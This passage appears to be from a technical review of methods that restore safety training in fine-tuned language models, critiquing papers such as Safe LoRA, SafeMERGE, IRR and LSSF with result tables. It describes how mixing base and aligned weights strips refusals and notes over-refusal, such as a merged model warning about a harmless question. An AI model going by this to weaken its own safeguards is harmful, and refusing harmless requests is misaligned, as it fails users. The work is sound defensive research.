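Thakkar and colleagues tested the models on 659 human-written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers (the red-team set) and 3,021 prompts from BeaverTails, another harm dataset, using a different safety classifier for each. The table shows harmful response rates, calculated from the share of safe answers they reported. Skill is the average over five tests in each field. ORPO and DPO train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and the researchers used both with LoRA to adjust the expert.

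| Model | Medical skill | Red-team | BeaverTails | Finance skill | Red-team | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain expert | 61.37 | 70.26% | 32.20% | 74.47 | 47.05% | 20.30% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.07 | 1.22% | 0.70% | 70.84 | 1.22% | 0.70% |
| Expert + ORPO | 59.75 | 54.18% | 18.54% | 74.14 | 50.38% | 16.26% |
| Expert + DPO | 59.45 | 60.40% | 31.48% | 70.42 | 64.95% | 31.52% |
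| SLERP of expert and Instruct | 62.20 | 7.74% | 4.54% | 73.24 | 7.59% | 3.75% |
| MergeAlign | 61.33 | 1.67% | 0.33% | 74.07 | 2.13% | 0.30% |

These are the best safety results of any method covered so far, and average skill fell by only 0.04 points in medicine and 0.40 in finance. Some individual finance scores changed much more. The score on conversational questions about company reports fell from 74.42 to 67.58, and the score for picking out names fell from 63.56 to 58.19, while one sentiment test rose from 65.56 to 74.32. The Instruct model was worse than the expert on the first two and better on the third, so the merged model picked up its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

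The comparison with ORPO and DPO favors the chat vector, which contains all of Meta's alignment training, while ORPO and DPO used 7,000 examples and a small adapter. Training all the weights with ORPO cut the medical expert's harmful rate on BeaverTails to 10.45%, still far above MergeAlign's. However, anyone who can download the Instruct model can use Meta's training without having to repeat it.

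Thakkar and colleagues also tried separate coefficients for the two vectors and found that setting both to 1 worked best. They tried no values above 1, so the true optimum may be higher. They also noticed that the merged model is about equally far from the expert and from the Instruct model, and suggested that this might explain the good trade-off. But by the merging formula, the merged model differs from the expert by τ_aligned and from the Instruct model by τ_domain, so equal distances mean only that the two vectors are about equally long.

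With Qwen2.5-7B models, the recipe made a code expert safer with little loss of coding ability, but it made a mathematics expert worse at mathematics and less safe. Randomly dropping half of each vector's entries beforehand improved the mathematics expert's safety and mathematical ability, but the model still performed poorly at mathematics.

### Mixing an aligned model with its base

The trade-off curve can also be followed in the other direction, towards less safety training. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) averaged aligned models with their own base models because alignment makes models overconfident. The mixtures often kept or improved accuracy and gave more realistic confidence. To check safety, they varied α, the aligned model's share of the mixture, for Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested the mixtures on ToxiGen, which covers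 hateful language (higher scores are safer), and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge (lower scores are safer).

| α | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
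| 1 (aligned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Mixing 10% of the base model into the aligned model removed about two thirds of Gemma's gain on ToxiGen and all of Qwen's. The loss of safety was out of proportion to the small share of the base model added.

Hu and colleagues argue that any such mixture is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone", and that mixing adds no new risk because anyone can download the base. Their results do not support the first claim. All nine Qwen mixtures score 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen. On WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, all nine Gemma mixtures and six of the nine Qwen mixtures score higher than either parent. The gaps are small and some may be noise, but an averaged model can clearly score outside the range of its two parents.

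The second claim leaves out the ability to follow instructions, which makes a model useful to someone with bad intentions. On IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, Gemma's base model satisfied 19% of the prompts. The mixture with α = 0.9 satisfied 76%, almost as many as the aligned model, even though it had lost most of the ToxiGen gain. Neither safety test measures refusal, though, so the sweep does not show how many harmful requests a mixture would answer. ToxiGen may not be very sensitive either, since Gemma's base and its first three mixtures all score exactly 43.2, which looks more like the floor of the test than identical behavior.

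### Past the aligned model

Hu and colleagues also pushed Gemma-3-12B beyond α = 1, adding more of the chat vector to a model that already had all of it. The model degraded somewhat right away and soon collapsed as α increased.

| α | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| 1.1 | 75.4% | 55.1% |
| 1.2 | 71.4% | 52.8% |
| 1.5 | 58.8% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 0.6% |

The row for 1.5 shows the result of adding a chat vector to an aligned model with γ = 0.5, the strength that RESTA uses with its own vector. This result supports Bhardwaj and colleagues' decision not to subtract the base model.

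Overshooting in this way reduces general ability, which ordinary skill tests can detect. Over-refusal is harder to detect because once a model refuses nearly every harmful request, increasing γ barely changes the harmful response rate, even if the model has begun refusing harmless questions about killing weeds or a stuck computer process. Over-refusal is therefore worth testing for at values of γ where that rate has levelled off.

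Thakkar and colleagues give an example from near that boundary. When asked how to make a walkway slippery, the medical expert model listed methods, while the merged model responded with a warning that people might fall. That warning is sensible if the person wants to hurt someone, but unhelpful if they are building a slide. Finding where caution turns into over-refusal would require testing harmless requests that sound alarming at every coefficient, and neither Thakkar and colleagues nor Farn and colleagues ran such a test.

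### Does one coefficient suit the next model?

There is probably no single coefficient that suits every safety vector, partly because a coefficient's effect depends on the vector's length. A vector twice as long needs half the coefficient to produce the same change. A coefficient (γ) of 0.5 lowered the task performance of RESTA's models by at most 1.22 points, while the same γ with Gemma's chat vector lowered the IFEval score by 18 points. The models and tests differ, but 0.5 clearly doesn't have the same effect in every case.

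Fine-tuning damages some models' safety more than others', so the strength needed varies even when the safety vector is fixed. RESTA's coefficient of 0.5 was enough for the fully fine-tuned Hindi model but too small for the LoRA code model. MergeAlign's two coefficients, both set to 1, worked in medicine, finance and code but failed in mathematics. Farn and colleagues chose α separately for each model and task.

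Computing γ from the weights to cancel the most drift may also cancel task learning. A new sweep over values of γ is safer, and the candidates are quick to make. Thakkar and colleagues needed three or four minutes on one GPU to merge a model. Most of the work is testing each candidate on its task, on harmful requests and on harmless ones.

Using a single number also gives every layer of the network the same strength. Thakkar and colleagues got their SLERP result by setting the shares by hand, taking the first and last layers entirely from the Instruct model and the middle layers entirely from the expert. In medicine, this gave a harmful response rate of 7.74%, compared with 11.48% for a uniform 70% Instruct share and 20.58% for a uniform 30% share. Neither uniform share gave better medical scores. Their finance figures for the layered recipe differ by about ten points between two tables,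 so only the medical comparison is of much use. It suggests that where a correction is applied matters as well as its strength. SafeMERGE is based on the same idea and mixes only some layers.

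## Is it enough to repair only the layers that drifted?

If fine-tuning damages safety training in only some layers, repairing just those layers should preserve more task skill than correcting the whole model. The difficulty is finding them. In *Safe LoRA*, Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed a test that needs only the published weights of the base and aligned models. Djuhera and colleagues use the same test in *SafeMERGE* but repair the layers differently.

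A "layer" in both methods is a single weight matrix with a LoRA update. Both groups mostly trained LoRA on the query and value matrices of the attention mechanism in each block, which gives 64 layers in Llama-2-7B and 56 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

### Scoring and repairing a layer

For each layer, both methods compute three things from the aligned weights, the base weights and the LoRA update ΔW:

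V = W_aligned − W_base

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

score = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

V is the layer's share of the chat vector, and Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Multiplying the update by C is meant to keep the part that agrees with alignment training. The cosine between the update before and after this multiplication is 1 if both point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

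The user sets a threshold τ, and a layer that scores below it counts as unsafe. Safe LoRA replaces the update in that layer with CΔW, which Hsu and colleagues call projection. SafeMERGE averages the update with the same layer of an adapter trained on refusals:

ΔW_merged = αΔW_fine-tuned + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

Layers that score above the threshold τ keep their fine-tuned updates, so raising τ repairs more layers. At τ = 1, SafeMERGE becomes an ordinary average of the two adapters.

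Hsu and colleagues hypothesize that departures from V are the root cause of the lost safety. When they built V from a deliberately unsafe copy instead of the base model, the harmfulness grades were nearly the same, so they made the base model the default.

### The score cannot see sign

V appears twice in C, so its sign cancels. Swapping the base and aligned models turns V into −V and leaves C exactly the same, which means that the score does not depend on which of the two models is the safe one. The sign of the update cancels too:

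cos(−ΔW, −CΔW) = cos(ΔW, CΔW)

An update ΔW and its opposite −ΔW always get the same score. The score is also never negative, because the cosine's numerator is ‖VᵀΔW‖² / ‖V‖.

Suppose a layer has two weights and alignment training changed only the first, so V = (1, 0). Multiplying an update by C keeps its first number and sets its second to zero.

| Update | Effect on the safety change | Score | Safe LoRA's result at τ = 0.7 |
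|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Repeats it | 1.0 | Unchanged |
| (−1, 0) | Reverses all of it | 1.0 | Unchanged |
| (−0.4, 0.3) | Reverses 40% of it | 0.8 | Unchanged |
| (0.1, 1) | Adds slightly to it | 0.1 | (0.1, 0) |

The update (−1, 0) fully returns the layer to the base model, yet it scores as perfectly safe. The last update barely affects the safety change, but it fails the test, and the layer loses nearly everything it learned. Djuhera and colleagues write that SafeMERGE merges layers whose updates are "sufficiently orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction". By this algebra, SafeMERGE catches perpendicular updates but treats opposed ones as safe.

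The score measures how much of an update falls along the directions that alignment training changed most, regardless of the update's sign along those directions. Because C multiplies the update from the left, the score reflects which outputs the update changes but not which inputs trigger the change.

*SLDR* (2026) makes the related objection that other ways of finding safety-critical layers do not explicitly show whether a layer pushes towards refusal or away from it. Its own measure strengthens a layer and records whether refusals rise or fall, which gives each layer a sign. The plain cosine between ΔW and V also gives a signed score, using the weights alone, and would give (−1, 0) a score of −1. Neither Hsu and colleagues nor Djuhera and colleagues tested whether this cosine would pick better layers.

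### Why the methods may work anyway

Harmless fine-tuning may seldom reverse the safety change directly. It may do most of its damage by moving the weights in unrelated directions, and the score does detect those updates. *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. Its method builds a narrower safety subspace from models edited to remove their refusal direction, then deletes the part of a task vector inside that subspace and keeps the rest, the opposite of Safe LoRA's projection. In the two-weight example, it would turn (−0.4, 0.3) into (0, 0.3), an ideal repair if the second weight holds only task learning. Safe LoRA's projection would give (−0.4, 0), which keeps the damage and removes the skill. Ma and colleagues report that their method removes the damage from task vectors made by similar refusal-removing edits, but acknowledge that when harmless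 training causes damage outside the subspace, the method does not fix it.

Another explanation is that Safe LoRA's projection mostly erases the update. A true projection would leave everything inside the subspace at full strength. Hsu and colleagues began with a true projection, Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, but replaced it with C because Ĉ took about 250 times as long to compute. If V is a square matrix of full rank, Ĉ is the identity matrix and changes nothing. The difference between two fully trained matrices would normally have full rank. But Hsu and colleagues report that Ĉ repaired a model trained on harmful data almost as well as C did, with a harmfulness grade of 1.18 against 1.055. Their V may have been rank-deficient, or rounding errors in the inverse may have affected the result.

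The faster matrix C instead multiplies the update by a separate factor along each direction, large where alignment training changed the layer a lot and small elsewhere. For a square matrix, the average of these factors equals the root-mean-square change that alignment training made to a single weight. If a typical weight changed by 0.001, the average factor is 0.001, so projecting a layer removes nearly all of its update outside a few strong directions. This resets the layer almost to its aligned state, which repairs damage of either sign.

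The results on purely harmful data fit this account. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and then projected every layer. The repaired model had a harmfulness grade of 1.055, compared with 1.058 for the original model. It scored 6.34 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, compared with 6.31 for the original.

### What Safe LoRA restored

Hsu and colleagues tested safety on the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 (safest) to 5. They fine-tuned on the purely harmful data, on Alpaca, and on 1,000 conversations to summarize with 100 harmful examples mixed in. They measured skill by MT-Bench score (out of 10) for the harmful and Alpaca data, and by percentage overlap with reference summaries for the summarization data.

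| Model and data | Skill, fine-tuned | Skill, Safe LoRA | Harm, original | Harm, fine-tuned | Harm, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, harmful only | 4.54 | 6.34 | 1.058 | 4.66 | 1.055 |
| Llama-2-7B, summaries + harmful | 50.66 | 49.79 | 1.058 | 2.63 | 1.297 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 5.06 | 5.62 | 1.058 | 2.25 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B, harmful only | 5.85 | 5.05 | 1.097 | 4.637 | 1.10 |
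| Llama-3-8B, summaries + harmful | 49.37 | 49.04 | 1.097 | 1.65 | 1.268 |
| Gemma, summaries + harmful | 49.95 | 46.49 | 1.033 | 3.803 | 2.209 |

The summarization results are the best test of selective repair because the model has a useful skill to preserve. With τ = 0.35, Safe LoRA projected just 7 of Llama-2's 64 layers, which removed most of the safety damage and lowered the summarization score by less than one point. Llama-3 needed projection in about 35% of its layers, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to its weaker alignment. Gemma remained far more harmful than it had been before fine-tuning, and its summarization score fell the most of the three.

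The right number of layers also depends on the data. When harmful examples made up 30% of the mixture, Hsu and colleagues projected 18 layers of Llama-2, which brought the grade down to about 1.2. At 50%, they projected 34 layers and brought it down to about 1.3. A user who doesn't know how much harmful material the training data contained would have to find the right number of layers by testing.

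Mixing ten safety examples into the training data did about as well as Safe LoRA on both Llama models, except on Alpaca. For the summaries, the grades were 1.32 on Llama-2 and 1.236 on Llama-3. On Alpaca, where the ten examples were a tiny share of some 50,000, the grade was 2.04, compared with 1.09 for Safe LoRA.

### What SafeMERGE restored

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four aligned models on GSM8K and PubMedQA and judged the answers with Llama Guard 3. Their comparison includes Safe LoRA, RESTA and SafeInstruct, which here mixes 2,500 safety examples into the fine-tuning data. The scores below are task accuracy in percent.

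| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | SafeInstruct | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 22.67 | 27.37 | 26.00 | 24.94 | 26.15 | 26.96 |
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 55.20 | 72.60 | 71.20 | 57.10 | 71.40 | 72.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.80 | 78.24 | 77.40 | 74.20 | 77.90 | 78.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 74.40 | 78.80 | 78.50 | 75.70 | 78.30 | 79.00 |
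| Qwen-2-7B, mathematics | 58.38 | 70.13 | 72.69 | 60.73 | 74.37 | 72.90 |
| Qwen-2-7B, medical | 73.60 | 79.60 | 80.00 | 75.80 | 82.80 | 80.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 54.60 | 77.00 | 77.80 | 56.30 | 78.10 | 78.40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medical | 73.20 | 78.80 | 79.20 | 74.20 | 79.10 | 79.50 |

The harmful response rates on DirectHarm for the same models were:

| Model and task | Original | Fine-tuned | SafeInstruct | RESTA | Safe LoRA | SafeMERGE |
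|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% | 7.5% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 5.0% | 12.5% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 10.7% | 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 11.3% | 28.3% | 12.5% | 11.9% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 11.3% | 23.5% | 11.8% | 10.3% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B, mathematics | 18.2% | 25.3% | 13.7% | 18.8% | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2-7B, medical | 18.2% | 26.0% | 12.5% | 18.5% | 19.5% | 8.5% |
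| Qwen-2.5-7B, mathematics | 14.2% | 22.1% | 12.5% | 18.3% | 19.4% | 10.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, medical | 14.2% | 20.2% | 13.1% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 11.1% |

SafeMERGE lost at most 0.41 points of task skill and gained some in six of the eight cases. On the medical Llama-2 model, RESTA was a little safer but erased nearly all of the new skill, scoring 57.1% against SafeMERGE's 72.2%. RESTA lost 2 to 21 points in all eight cases, while Bhardwaj and colleagues had measured losses of at most 1.22. Part of this difference may come from the vector, because Djuhera and colleagues didn't have the original harmful data and built a replacement from two public datasets. If their vector was longer, it would do more damage at the same coefficient.

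They also tested a version of Farn and colleagues' averaging, which likewise lost a lot of skill. But they write this method as the fine-tuned weights plus half of the aligned model's weights, which isn't an average. Unless the formula is a notation error, we can conclude little about plain averaging from this result.

For every model except Llama-2, SafeMERGE produced fewer harmful answers than the original model did before fine-tuning. After mathematics training, for example, it cut Llama-3.1's rate of harmful answers from 28.3% to 8.8%, below the original 11.3%. Restoring lost safety cannot bring the rate below the original, so part of the gain must be new safety training. That training comes from the refusal adapter, which on its own lowered Llama-3.1's rate to 6.3%. Safe LoRA has no such adapter and never went below the original rate in these tests.

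The source of the refusals may matter to practitioners because new refusal training brings a risk of over-refusal, which Djuhera and colleagues did not measure. General ability barely changed in their tests, but the MMLU result for Llama-2 is uninformative because its score of 23.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions.

The choice of judge appears to matter little in these experiments. A second classifier, ShieldGemma, gave rates within 1.3 points of Llama Guard's in every case. Ma and colleagues found a much larger gap between Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier, with Llama Guard's rates 10 to 40 points higher.

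### Thresholds, mixing weights and the choice of layers

Djuhera and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best. Qwen-2 did best at 0.65, Llama-2 at 0.7 and Llama-3.1 at 0.75. At these settings SafeMERGE merged 28 of 64 layers in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. The repair is therefore only loosely selective, since it merges 44% to 61% of the layers. Merging eight layers already cut harmful answers substantially, and each further layer improved safety but reduced skill somewhat.

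*Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) found something similar with a different merging method. It started with a merged model that was safer than its base, restored selected layers to their base weights, and measured safety again on three benchmarks. Most of these replacements lowered the safety score. The gains were therefore spread over many layers, and repairing only a few would have captured only part of them.

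The best mixes gave the refusal adapter a weight of only 0.1 to 0.4 and the fine-tuned adapter the rest. TIES and DARE, two more elaborate ways of combining the adapters, did no better than a plain weighted average.

Djuhera and colleagues tuned these settings on the same questions they used for the final scores. They checked one case, Llama-3.1 on mathematics, by tuning on 20% of the data and testing on the remaining 80%. The best threshold was again about 0.7, and the results were similar.

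To justify the cosine, they replaced it with the Euclidean distance, which also grows with the size of the update:

| Model and rule for choosing layers | GSM8K | DirectHarm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no repair | 78.24 | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Euclidean distance | 42.10 | 17.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cosine | 78.50 | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B, no repair | 70.13 | 25.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B, Euclidean distance | 45.30 | 15.8% |
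| Qwen-2-7B, cosine | 72.90 | 8.2% |

The gap between the cosine and Euclidean rules is surprisingly large. Both rules only decide where to average the same two adapters, yet the Euclidean version of Llama-3.1 scored more than 30 points below the model with no mathematics training. A poor choice of layers seems unlikely to do that much harm on its own. A more useful control would merge the same number of layers, chosen at random. If it did about as well as the cosine rule, SafeMERGE's gains would come from the refusal adapter and the averaging, and choosing layers by cosine would add little.

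Another missing comparison is with brief retraining on safety examples after fine-tuning, which Guo and colleagues found very effective. Training SafeMERGE's refusal adapter took more safety examples than that retraining did.

### Tests by other groups

The most detailed independent test covers Safe LoRA. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models on four tasks with checkable answers. They asked each model 1,840 harmful questions and judged the answers with Llama Guard 3. For GSM8K and a set of science questions, the table compares the most accurate model each method produced across several training settings.

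| Model and task | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, Safe LoRA | Harmful, LoRA | Harmful, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 35.78 | 32.68 | 11.23% | 7.23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68.46 | 67.78 | 6.93% | 3.18% |
| Qwen-3-4B, mathematics | 72.78 | 79.08 | 8.46% | 6.94% |
| Qwen-3-8B, mathematics | 76.80 | 81.58 | 7.03% | 5.86% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, science | 55.40 | 47.40 | 10.76% | 8.27% |
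| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 74.07 | 69.93 | 3.62% | 6.72% |
| Qwen-3-4B, science | 75.27 | 76.80 | 14.15% | 8.31% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | 77.73 | 75.93 | 5.71% | 9.74% |

Safe LoRA made all four mathematics models safer, but it made two of the four science models less safe and less accurate. Even when the safest Safe LoRA model was chosen, Qwen-3-8B on science gave more harmful answers than with plain LoRA (6.57% against 5.71%) and lost ten points of accuracy. In several of these cases plain LoRA had done little damage, so Safe LoRA had little to repair.

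The other two tasks show how a repair can look better than it is. Training on multiple-choice science questions taught Qwen-3-4B to answer almost everything with a single letter, including harmful requests, and Llama Guard marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. The model's harmful response rate was 48.74%, and Safe LoRA cut it to 5.75%. Much of that drop may have happened because the model was writing coherent sentences again. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring coherence alongside safety.

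*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a library for comparing repair methods, lists SafeMERGE as an example of layer-level repair and notes that narrower repairs depend more on finding where safety is located in the model. This is a particular concern for a score that cannot distinguish sign. Ma and colleagues point out that SafeMERGE's developers tested it only with fixed harmful prompts, so their results do not show whether the repaired models would withstand an attacker who adapts to them.

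## Can safety be isolated in a small part of the weights?

Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE treat each weight matrix as a unit, so they cannot separate a useful change from a harmful one in the same matrix. Other methods target individual weights, or certain directions within each matrix. If refusal depends on a small part of the weights that task learning barely uses, these methods could repair safety with almost no loss of skill. Researchers disagree about whether this condition holds in real models.

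### Removing the changes that oppose safety

*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced IRR ("identify, remove and recalibrate"), which checks each weight separately. It first compares the fine-tuning change at that weight with the safety vector, here the aligned model minus an unsafe copy trained on 1,000 harmful questions and answers. It flags the change as suspect if the two have opposite signs or if either is zero. The cosine score in Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE cannot make this distinction for individual weights.

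IRR then ranks the suspect weights by how much refusal depends on them. For each weight, it calculates how steeply the log-probability of a refusal changes with that weight on a set of harmful questions, and averages the squared slopes to get an importance score. It resets the most important ρ% of the suspect weights to their aligned values, where the user chooses ρ.

In the toy model from the first section, the safety vector was (0.2, 0.0, 0.4) and mathematics training changed the weights by (−0.1, 0.8, −0.3). All three changes are suspect, the second only because its safety entry is zero. If the second weight has a low importance score, IRR keeps its change of 0.8 and resets the other two weights to their aligned values, giving 1.0, 0.3 and 2.0. Unlike adding a safety vector, resetting a weight cannot overshoot the aligned value.

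Some of the changes that IRR resets will also have helped with the task. To compensate, each time it resets a weight i, it shifts the weights it kept by

δ* = −(θᵢ,fine-tuned − θᵢ,aligned) / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ × (column i of H⁻¹)

where the matrix H describes how the error on task examples curves as the weights move. The formula comes from research on shrinking networks and gives the adjustment that should raise the error least. It needs some task data, but eight examples worked as well as a thousand.

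Wu and colleagues tested IRR on Llama-2-7B-Chat after full fine-tuning. A safety classifier judged the responses, and the harmful response rates below are averages over CatQA, HEx-PHI and 2,132 requests from a third set. The original model's rate was 0.05%.

| Fine-tuning data | Measure | Fine-tuned | RESTA | Safe LoRA | IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K accuracy | 43.06 | 41.93 | 22.61 | 42.91 |
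| Mathematics | Harmful | 19.88% | 0.74% | 0.09% | 0.44% |
| Code | HumanEval score | 19.02 | 14.88 | 11.89 | 18.96 |
| Code | Harmful | 30.01% | 1.24% | 0.15% | 1.04% |
| Chinese | Chinese MMLU accuracy | 36.85 | 33.03 | – | 37.08 |
| Chinese | Harmful | 9.95% | 1.17% | – | 1.17% |

The table omits Safe LoRA's Chinese results because the published row repeats the mathematics row in every column, probably by mistake. All the repairs removed nearly all of the harmful answers, but they differed in how much task skill they preserved, and IRR lost almost none. Safe LoRA scored 22.61% in mathematics, almost the same as the 22.74% that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured for Llama-2 before any fine-tuning. This fits the suspicion that Safe LoRA's projection mostly erases the fine-tuning update.

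The part that IRR resets is not always small. Wu and colleagues set ρ, the share of safety-opposing changes that IRR resets, to 60% for mathematics, 10% for code and 80% for Chinese. If about half of all changes oppose the safety vector, as expected by chance, IRR undid roughly 30%, 5% and 40% of the changes made by fine-tuning.

They also removed randomly chosen changes instead of the selected ones. This still improved safety but reduced task skill much more. Using importance alone, without the sign test, was also much worse, while skipping the recalibration made little difference. They did not test over-refusal.

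### Keeping only a low-rank part of the safety vector

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of one row. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-1 pieces and gives each piece a strength, called its singular value. For a 2 by 2 matrix:

| | Original | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
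| Row 1 | 5, 4 | 4.5, 4.5 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| Row 2 | 4, 5 | 4.5, 4.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |

The singular values are 9 and 1. Keeping only the first piece gives a rank-1 approximation that is off by 0.5 in each entry. Researchers usually measure a piece's share by its squared singular value, so the first piece accounts for 81/82, or 98.8%, of this matrix.

*LSSF* applies this idea to a safety vector. The researchers ran 128 harmful questions and the aligned model's refusals through the model, recorded the outputs of each weight matrix, and used SVD to find the strongest directions in those outputs. They then kept only the part of the safety vector that writes to these directions and added it to the fine-tuned model:

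θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + αPv

Here v is the safety vector, P is the projection onto the chosen directions and α is the strength. The strongest directions also get extra weight.

*LSSF* uses entropy to choose the rank. If pᵢ is the share of piece i, that piece contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ, and the method keeps the smallest number of pieces whose contributions exceed a fraction η of the total. In the example, the first piece holds 98.8% of the matrix but contributes only 18% of the entropy, because −p log p is close to zero when p is close to 1. With η = 0.9, the rule would therefore keep both pieces.

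Real matrices also keep many of their directions. At η = 0.9, the share of directions kept by two attention matrices in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B differed by more than 30%, so at least one of them must have kept about a third or more.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on news classification, question classification and medical dialogue, with harmful examples mixed in. The table shows accuracy for the two classification tasks and overlap with reference answers for medical dialogue. It also shows the rate of harmful responses on CatQA, as judged by Llama Guard 3.

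| Model and task | Skill, fine-tuned | Skill, RESTA | Skill, LSSF | Harmful, fine-tuned | Harmful, RESTA | Harmful, LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 81% | 8% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 88% | 28% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 88% | 19% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, questions | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 88% | 38% | 1% |
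| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 85% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 88% | 3% | 1% |

LSSF was at least as safe as RESTA in every case and kept far more of Llama's skill. The comparison puts RESTA at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers added the safety vector with a coefficient of 1, twice the value Bhardwaj and colleagues used.

Another experiment gives better evidence that the low-rank part is special. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, which raised its refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, from 87% to 98%. But its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.3 to 20.0, and its IFEval score fell from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the low-rank part of the weight change to the original model also gave a 98% refusal rate, without lowering the other two scores, which were 68.5 and 81.9.

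The researchers conclude that the safety subspace is separate from general capabilities, but their method for finding it does not establish this. The 128 examples were all harmful questions with refusals, so the strongest directions may be the ones the layer uses for any text. Their proof that the safety vector shares this subspace assumes that the part that damages general ability has little effect on these outputs, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The strongest directions alone were also not enough. With η = 0.5, they needed more than 2.5 times their usual weight to match the safety that η above 0.8 gave without extra weight.

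### Learning which changes to keep

Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, use training to make the selection. Their method, SOMF, multiplies every entry of the task vector τ by a mask value between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, the repaired model is

θ_repaired = θ_aligned + m ⊙ τ

where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A mask value of 0 resets a weight to its aligned value, and 1 keeps the fine-tuned value. Each mask value depends on a trainable number w:

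m = σ((w + log(u / (1 − u))) / T)

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, u is a random number from that range, and a small T pushes m towards 0 or 1. The randomness lets training try both settings. Ordinary gradient methods can adjust w because m changes smoothly with w. Yi and colleagues trained the mask with DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. In the version that worked best in most tests, they rounded the mask to 0 or 1.

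They tested two models that had little or no safety training, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored with LoRA and TinyLlama-1.1B with full fine-tuning. They aligned both using about 50,000 preference pairs, then fine-tuned them on the same five domains that Bhardwaj and colleagues used. To measure safety, they had GPT-3.5 compare each answer with the unaligned base model's answer and choose the safer one or declare a tie, rather than calculating a harmful response rate. Some of the scores are negative, so they are probably wins minus losses.

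| Model and test (higher is safer) | Aligned | Fine-tuned | RESTA | SOMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-7B, CatQA | 76.2 | 37.2 | 52.1 | 77.1 |
| WizardLM-7B, BeaverTails | 52.8 | 8.2 | 9.1 | 33.6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, CatQA | 33.8 | 20.3 | 39.1 | 43.5 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, BeaverTails | 46.8 | 29.4 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

These averages over the five domains were recalculated from each domain's figures. The published table swaps the last two averages in the bottom row, which makes SOMF look better than RESTA when it was slightly worse. SOMF's advantage in task skill is clearer. It never lost more than 1.1 points, while RESTA cut TinyLlama's GSM8K accuracy from 15.1% to 2.9%.

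One mask can also work for several models. A plain average of four fine-tuned WizardLM models scored 38.5 for safety on CatQA, and a shared mask raised the score to 82.6. The mask also lowered the merged model's mathematics score from 11.3 to 8.2. An unrounded mask avoided that loss and still gave a safety score of 76.9.

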